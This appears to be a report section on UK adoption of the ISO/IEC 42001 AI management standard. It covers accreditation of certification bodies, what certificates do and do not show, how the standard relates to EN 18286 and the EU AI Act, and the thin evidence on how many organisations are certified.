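BSI was the first body in the UKAS pilot to gain accreditation, which it announced on 17 November 2025. Some accounts give the date as January 2026, probably because the news from UKAS circulated then. For example, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) is dated 27 January. By March 2026, UKAS had also accredited ISOQAR and LRQA. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 8 June, adds TÜV UK, so buyers have at least four accredited bodies to choose from. UKAS has since ended the pilot and handles new applications through its ordinary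 operations. Its online directory lists the bodies currently accredited.

UKAS referred only to ISO/IEC 17021-1 when it announced BSI's accreditation. Its current page, *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, also includes ISO/IEC 42006. Neither page gives the date UKAS began applying the newer standard in full.

BSI already had accreditation from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, and gained it from the US body ANAB in March 2026. BSI (2026) describes itself as the first certification body to hold all three.

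BSI (2025) announced that it was "the first certification body in the world accredited by" UKAS. This is true, but "in the world" adds no information and could be misread as a claim that BSI was the first to be accredited by anyone. UKAS is only one of many national accreditation bodies. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. It had accredited the US firm Schellman by the start of October 2024, as Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024) reported. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited certificate from Schellman the following month, a year before BSI's announcement. RvA had accredited DNV, another certification body, by February 2025.

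### What a certificate covers

The AWS certificate shows how much depends on scope. When AWS announced it in November 2024, it covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It provided no information about AWS's other services. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers readers to the certificate for the list of services covered.

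AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. This is decent evidence that the company kept its management system running for a year, but it does not show how often Transcribe gets words wrong or whether a model on Bedrock will give dangerous instructions. Auditors check that a company has processes for testing such things and follows them, but they do not test the models. BSI sells model testing as a separate service.

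The same limits apply to companies that develop the most capable models. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy think tank, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but that these do not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent people from misusing Claude. The standard also lets management decide how much residual risk to accept, so a developer could follow its own process, release a dangerous model and keep its certificate.

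The certification rules are meant to prevent companies from claiming more than a certificate shows. Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. Certified companies may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the auditor has approved one. Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, except in rare cases where the client has restricted this information.

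In its November 2025 announcement, BSI overstated what certification shows, much as it had in its brochure. It told organisations that certification would demonstrate that their AI systems "are developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically".

Defenders of certification reply that examining a company's processes is useful even if it proves nothing about a particular model. Bologa argues that certification gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a supplier manages AI. She adds that governments have offered little else, since the EU has postponed some of its most demanding rules and the UK has no general AI law. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told her that it is hard for rigid laws to keep up with the technology, while standards gave his company a structure for managing AI risk.

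This argument is fair for a buyer who would otherwise have to rely on a sales brochure, because an auditor can inspect internal records that the buyer would never see. But the audit report is normally confidential, so the buyer learns only that the supplier passed. A certificate can help a buyer choose between a certified supplier and an uncertified one, but it is much less useful for comparing two certified suppliers. Buyers would learn more by asking each supplier for its statement of applicability.

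### The government's assurance roadmap

The UK government published its roadmap for independent checks of AI on 3 September 2025, while UKAS's pilot was still under way. It considered three ways to raise the quality of firms that provide such checks: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It preferred to start with certifying professionals, writing that the market was "not yet mature enough to fully realise" the benefits of the other two.

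Its reasons for doubting accreditation were mostly practical. AI assurance firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and few suitable standards existed. It also warned that certifying methods could be slow and expensive for small firms, and could give the impression that experts agreed when they didn't.

The UK government was considering the whole AI assurance market, including firms that test models for bias or security, and was not rejecting ISO/IEC 42001. It thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to improve quality in the near term, and it cited the UKAS pilot as an early but limited example. UKAS welcomed the roadmap that month and presented its pilot as part of the same strategy, without mentioning the government's reservations. Some of these reservations matter less now that UKAS accredits several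 certification bodies, but accrediting more bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 does not solve the shortage of standards for other kinds of AI assurance.

### Why certification does not satisfy EU law

UK companies that sell AI in the EU may have to comply with its AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

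ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of answers about standards for the Act, explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, which gives companies and customers across Europe a common reference but still no legal advantage. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, reminds buyers in its catalogue entry for the Irish edition, *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), that only standards cited in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity.

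European standards bodies adopted EN 18286, the standard the Commission requested, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the AI Act. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a webinar by three BSI certification staff, compares the standard with ISO/IEC 42001.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Does the organisation govern its AI responsibly? | Does the provider's quality system keep each AI system compliant with the AI Act? |
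| Main users | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Checks on design | Requirements for processes, with a choice of controls | Verification and validation of each system |
| After release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system on the market |
| Serious incidents | No equivalent to the Act's reporting duty | Procedures for reporting to authorities |
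| Presumption under Article 17 | No | Yes, since October 2026 |

Naderi and colleagues found that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap heavily in areas such as leadership, planning, staff competence and internal review. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has a head start on EN 18286, but would still have to do most of the work on individual systems. They also warned that EN 18286 offers less to providers whose AI is not high-risk. By their analysis, about 16% of its content would not apply to these providers, and another 37% would need reinterpretation.

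The presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October 2026, when the EU cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's press release of 23 July, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), had prematurely said that the standard provided this presumption. Two days before the release, BSI's own staff had correctly told the webinar audience that the EU had not yet cited the standard.

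The distinction would matter to the recruitment firm if its tool's supplier also sold to customers in the EU, because the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. The supplier, as the provider, would need the quality management system, and the recruitment firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could not replace it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside checks, such as medical devices.

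BSI hopes to audit companies under the Act too. In November 2025 it said it was being evaluated to become a notified body, an organisation that an EU country authorises to check products against EU law. If approved, BSI could offer these checks together with ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

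## How far UK organisations have adopted the standards

Nobody appears to have published a count of UK organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The databases that could provide one are incomplete, and the available estimates of the world total come from companies that sell training or software for the standard. Surveys use a looser measure than certification, and most companies that describe their experience publicly have a success to announce.

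### Counting certificates

The ISO Survey, ISO's annual count of valid certificates to its management system standards, is the natural source for adoption figures. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the 2024 edition, lists sixteen standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. The survey had probably not yet begun to collect data on the standard, which was only a year old. Low numbers cannot explain the omission, because the list includes ISO 29001, a quality standard for the oil and gas industry with 26 certificates worldwide.

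Two commercial estimates partly fill the gap. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) puts the number of certified organisations worldwide at about 350 by mid-2026. NovelVista, which sells a lead auditor course, takes this figure from unnamed "industry compilations" and acknowledges that no official register exists. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, claims there were fewer than 500 as of early 2026. It uses the figure to persuade firms that they can still gain an early advantage, so it has a reason to prefer a low one. It also calls ISO/IEC 42001 the leading candidate for a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, although the European Commission had asked for a different standard. The two estimates are compatible but only a rough guide.

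For comparison, GlobalSTD reports 96,709 certificates worldwide in 2024 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. That is between 190 and 280 for every organisation in the ISO/IEC 42001 estimates. The UK was among the ten countries with the most ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, so it had at least 2,217, the lowest total in that group. The highest total, 33,359, is almost certainly China's, which would put the UK at no more than 6,758.

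If the ratio of ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO/IEC 27001 certificates were the same in the UK as in the rest of the world, between about 8 and 35 UK organisations would hold ISO/IEC 42001. This is probably too low, because the UK has a large AI industry and several accredited certification bodies. If the world estimates are anywhere near right, the UK total is in the dozens or low hundreds. Comparing the two standards is also a little unfair, because ISO/IEC 42001 is less than three years old and ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2005.

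### Why the totals differ

The worldwide total of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates doubled in a year from 47,291 in 2023, while certificates for ISO 45001, on health and safety at work, nearly tripled. Demand is unlikely to have grown that fast, and a change in how ISO gets its data is a better explanation. ISO used to ask accredited certification bodies how many valid certificates they had, and warned that totals fluctuated with the number of bodies taking part (ISO, 2017). The 2024 figures come from IAF CertSearch, a database run for the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies. If ISO adds ISO/IEC 42001 to the survey, part of that standard's early growth may also come from better reporting.

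The IAF required accredited certification bodies to upload their certificates to CertSearch by 26 October 2024. UKAS's *Activation of CertSearch account* (2024) warned UK bodies that missing the deadline would put their accreditation at risk. UKAS also let them transfer records automatically from CertCheck, its own database, if they turned the transfer on.

By contrast, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, declined to enforce the rule. In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, it warned that publishing a client's details without consent could breach confidentiality. It also listed ISO/IEC 42001 among particularly sensitive certification programmes. A UK company that used a German certification body could therefore be missing from CertSearch. IAF CertSearch (2025) has offered daily statistics since October 2025, but these cover only what certification bodies upload.

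National databases can both miss UK firms and include foreign ones. CertCheck would miss a UK firm certified under Dutch or American accreditation, and BSI had only Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 until November 2025. CertCheck would also include foreign firms, because UKAS accredits bodies that work abroad. BSI's client directory can't provide a UK total either, since LRQA and other competitors also issue accredited certificates. The number of certificates can also differ from the number of organisations or sites. For example, the 96,709 certificates to ISO/IEC 27001 covered 179,877 sites.

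None of these sources counts unaccredited certificates. When BSI announced its UKAS accreditation, it warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited audit providers. BSI competes with those providers, so it has an interest in giving this warning. But UKAS also asked applicants to its pilot how many non-accredited certificates they had issued, and publishing the answers would improve the count with little effort.

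### What BSI's polling shows

The polling company FocalData surveyed business leaders for BSI in February 2025 and again between 14 and 25 August. The poll covered more than 850 people in Australia, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US. In BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025), 26% of them said their organisation was taking steps to align to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI gives no UK or February figure for this answer, so the poll doesn't show how common this was in the UK or whether it was becoming more common. If respondents were split equally between countries, about 106 were in the UK, so even a UK figure would be a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about eight points either way for a result of 26%.

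About 220 respondents (26%) chose "taking steps to align", which could mean anything from buying the text of the standard to booking an audit. If fewer than 500 organisations in the world held certificates months later, very few of those 220 can have had one. Only 24% of respondents said their organisation had an AI governance programme, rising to 34% in large businesses. Some of the 26% were therefore aligning to a management standard without a programme to manage AI, which suggests they had made little progress.

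The changes between the two waves raise further doubts.

| Answer | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal processes control the use of AI | 15% | 47% |
| Voluntary codes of practice govern the use of AI | 19% | 34% |
| Nobody monitors employees' use of AI | 10% | 24% |
| The organisation has a process for assessing AI risk | 28% | 30% |
| The leader knows which data sources the organisation uses for its AI | 35% | 28% |

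The change between February and August should carry little weight, although BSI describes its direction as positive. It is hard to believe that formal control of AI tripled in six months while unmonitored use more than doubled and risk assessment barely changed. A difference in the sample or in the wording of the questions seems a more likely cause. The August figures may be reasonable as a snapshot.

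The poll also encourages firms to buy services that BSI sells, and *Trust in AI* ends with several pages on BSI's training, pre-certification assessment and certification. This does not make the answers false, but asking whether firms had bought the standard, completed an internal audit or applied for certification would have been more informative. Similarly, 54% of leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them, but this does not show that they would pay for validation or insist on it from suppliers.

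More recently, BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) put the share of organisations with an AI governance programme at 38%. A rise from 24% would fit with the spread of AI, but the figure covers governance of any kind and does not measure adoption of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Independent figures on AI use

Government statistics are better evidence of how many UK businesses might need the standard than of how many use it. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of UK businesses used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, according to the government's AI adoption survey. Business Matters' *How UK Businesses Can Prepare for Responsible AI Use* (2026) cites a similar figure of around 35% from the Office for National Statistics. On any count of UK businesses, a third is hundreds of thousands of firms. Even if every certified organisation in the world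 were British, well under 1% of those firms would be certified.

That denominator is too broad, because a shop that uses a chatbot to write product descriptions has little reason to pay for an audit. A fairer one would be firms that sell AI or use it for decisions about people, but the overall adoption rate does not identify them. The government report, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), also has sections on using AI responsibly and on usage policies. These subjects are more relevant to AI management systems than the adoption rate is, though a firm can write a chatbot policy without knowing about ISO/IEC 42001.

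Kelly (2026), in *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*, reported that rising AI adoption had led to a surge in investment in governance and security. Some of that money may go on ISO/IEC 42001, but firms can also spend it on software, lawyers or their own staff.

### What individual companies did

Accelleo, a UK company that supplies AI to the defence sector, received its certificate from BSI in April 2026. According to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), the scope covers all of the company's AI work: advice, its own and commercial AI technologies, and computing infrastructure in the UK. This is unusually broad, though as a specialist Accelleo has fewer unrelated activities to leave out. It already held ISO/IEC 27001. James Hannam, its chief information security officer, said defence customers cannot rely on a single standard, so the company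 had mapped and combined the frameworks used in the UK, US and EU. BSI gives no cost or timetable. BSI has also certified Darktrace, a Cambridge cyber security company that likewise sells AI to customers with strong reasons to worry about security.

Synthesia's motive was more internal. It wanted the structure for managing AI risk that Alexandru Voica described to CEPA. CEPA's article does not give the certification body, scope or cost for Synthesia. It reports that the company was valued at $4 billion after raising $200 million, so the price of an audit was probably not much of an obstacle.

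TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK, a logistics company, provides the most detailed account. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents and computer code. Three of the six authors worked for the company, so the paper is partly a self-assessment. It reports no certificate or cost, but it does show what the work involved.

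TVS already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It compared them with ISO/IEC 42001 in eight groups of requirements and marked three for particular attention:

- For AI risks, the company already rated likelihood and impact under its information security system. Its difficulty was keeping up with new risks, so its AI team began collecting research papers in a database that staff could search.
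- For monitoring, the team recorded the number of questions and users, response times and the length of conversations.
- For continual improvement, it held 24 half-hour interviews with IT staff. Sixteen praised the assistant's ability to find company information, while 13 wanted more technical detail.

The interviews are a sensible way to meet part of the standard with little effort, taking about 12 hours of conversation plus the analysis. The monitoring was less convincing, because heavy use does not show that the answers are right. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the usage figures as a starting point for measures of performance and safety. They describe no AI system impact assessment, although their mapping includes the clause on carrying one out. TVS had begun to build an AIMS, but the paper does not show that it had finished one.

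Combining audits can also save effort. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, just outside the UK, gained ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates from the British Assessment Bureau after a combined audit, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). The auditors raised no nonconformities.

Companies announce results like that one, but neither they nor their certification bodies have reason to publicise a failed stage 2 audit, a project abandoned over its cost or a lapsed certificate. The announced cases can show how firms adopt the standard and what they hope to gain, but not how often they succeed or whether their AI became safer.

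### Why use of ISO/IEC 23894 leaves so little trace

There is even less evidence on the use of ISO/IEC 23894, because organisations cannot be certified to it and so CertSearch and the ISO Survey have no data on it. A firm can also copy the standard's list of risk sources into its ordinary risk register without mentioning the standard there. BSI's sales of the text would be the closest measure of adoption, but some buyers will never apply it and others will share one copy across a company.

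BSI's 2025 report lists ISO/IEC 23894 among the standards it sells but gives no polling figure for it. The 30% of leaders who reported a process for assessing AI risk could have based it on ISO/IEC 23894, on the NIST framework or on their own judgement. The TVS paper names ISO/IEC 23894 as one of the standards on which ISO/IEC 42001 builds, but does not attribute any of the company's own risk process to it. The standard may have more influence than these sources show, particularly because the teams that audit AI management systems must know it, but nobody has measured that influence.

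### What encourages and discourages uptake

An existing ISO management system looks like the clearest practical advantage for organisations adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Accelleo already had ISO/IEC 27001, Dynascale combined its audits for the two standards, and TVS could concentrate on three of eight groups of requirements. BSI markets ISO/IEC 42001 directly to firms that hold ISO/IEC 27001, as the next step from security to "leadership in responsible AI". The UK's ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, of which there are at least 2,217, are therefore probably the best indication of where new customers will come from.

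Demand from buyers is a plausible reason for adoption, but the evidence is mixed. Amtivo, a UK certification body, lists trust among customers and partners as a common reason for certification, and Accelleo's account supports this for defence. Yet attendees at the AI Standards Hub's 2026 summit named low demand for independent checks as one of the field's biggest gaps. Both could be true if a few sectors ask for certificates and most customers do not. Published tender documents would help settle this by showing whether buyers require ISO/IEC 42001, give credit for it or never mention it.

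Expected regulation has probably encouraged some firms to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for partly mistaken reasons. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe it as a harmonised standard and TVS's work on it as a route towards compliance with the EU's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it is an international standard but not a harmonised one. Its management routines would still be useful preparation, but a supplier of high-risk AI with a limited budget has good reason to start with EN 18286, which the European Commission requested for the Act.

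UK organisations have only a weak legal incentive to seek certification, because the UK has no general AI law and no general duty to hold a certificate. The government's 2025 assurance roadmap favoured a voluntary market, and its web page now carries a notice that it dates from the former Starmer government. Firms therefore have little basis for predicting whether ministers will require certification, reward it in public contracts or do neither.

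Cost is the main obstacle for small firms, although nobody in these cases gives a figure. Amtivo says its price depends on the size of the organisation, the complexity of its AI, the number of sites or systems and the organisation's role in relation to the AI. Firms also face costs beyond the audit fee. CEPA's Anda Bologa expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. A small supplier with no ISO/IEC 27001 certification, no EU customers and no buyers asking for a certificate could reasonably use ISO/IEC 42001 as a checklist and skip the audit.

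*LAAF* attributes the thin evidence on adoption to accredited certification having begun only in 2024–2025. UKAS-accredited certificates have been available for just over a year. A firm that started from nothing when BSI gained its UKAS accreditation might only now be reaching its first audit, so a low count in 2026 does not yet show that UK firms have rejected the standard.
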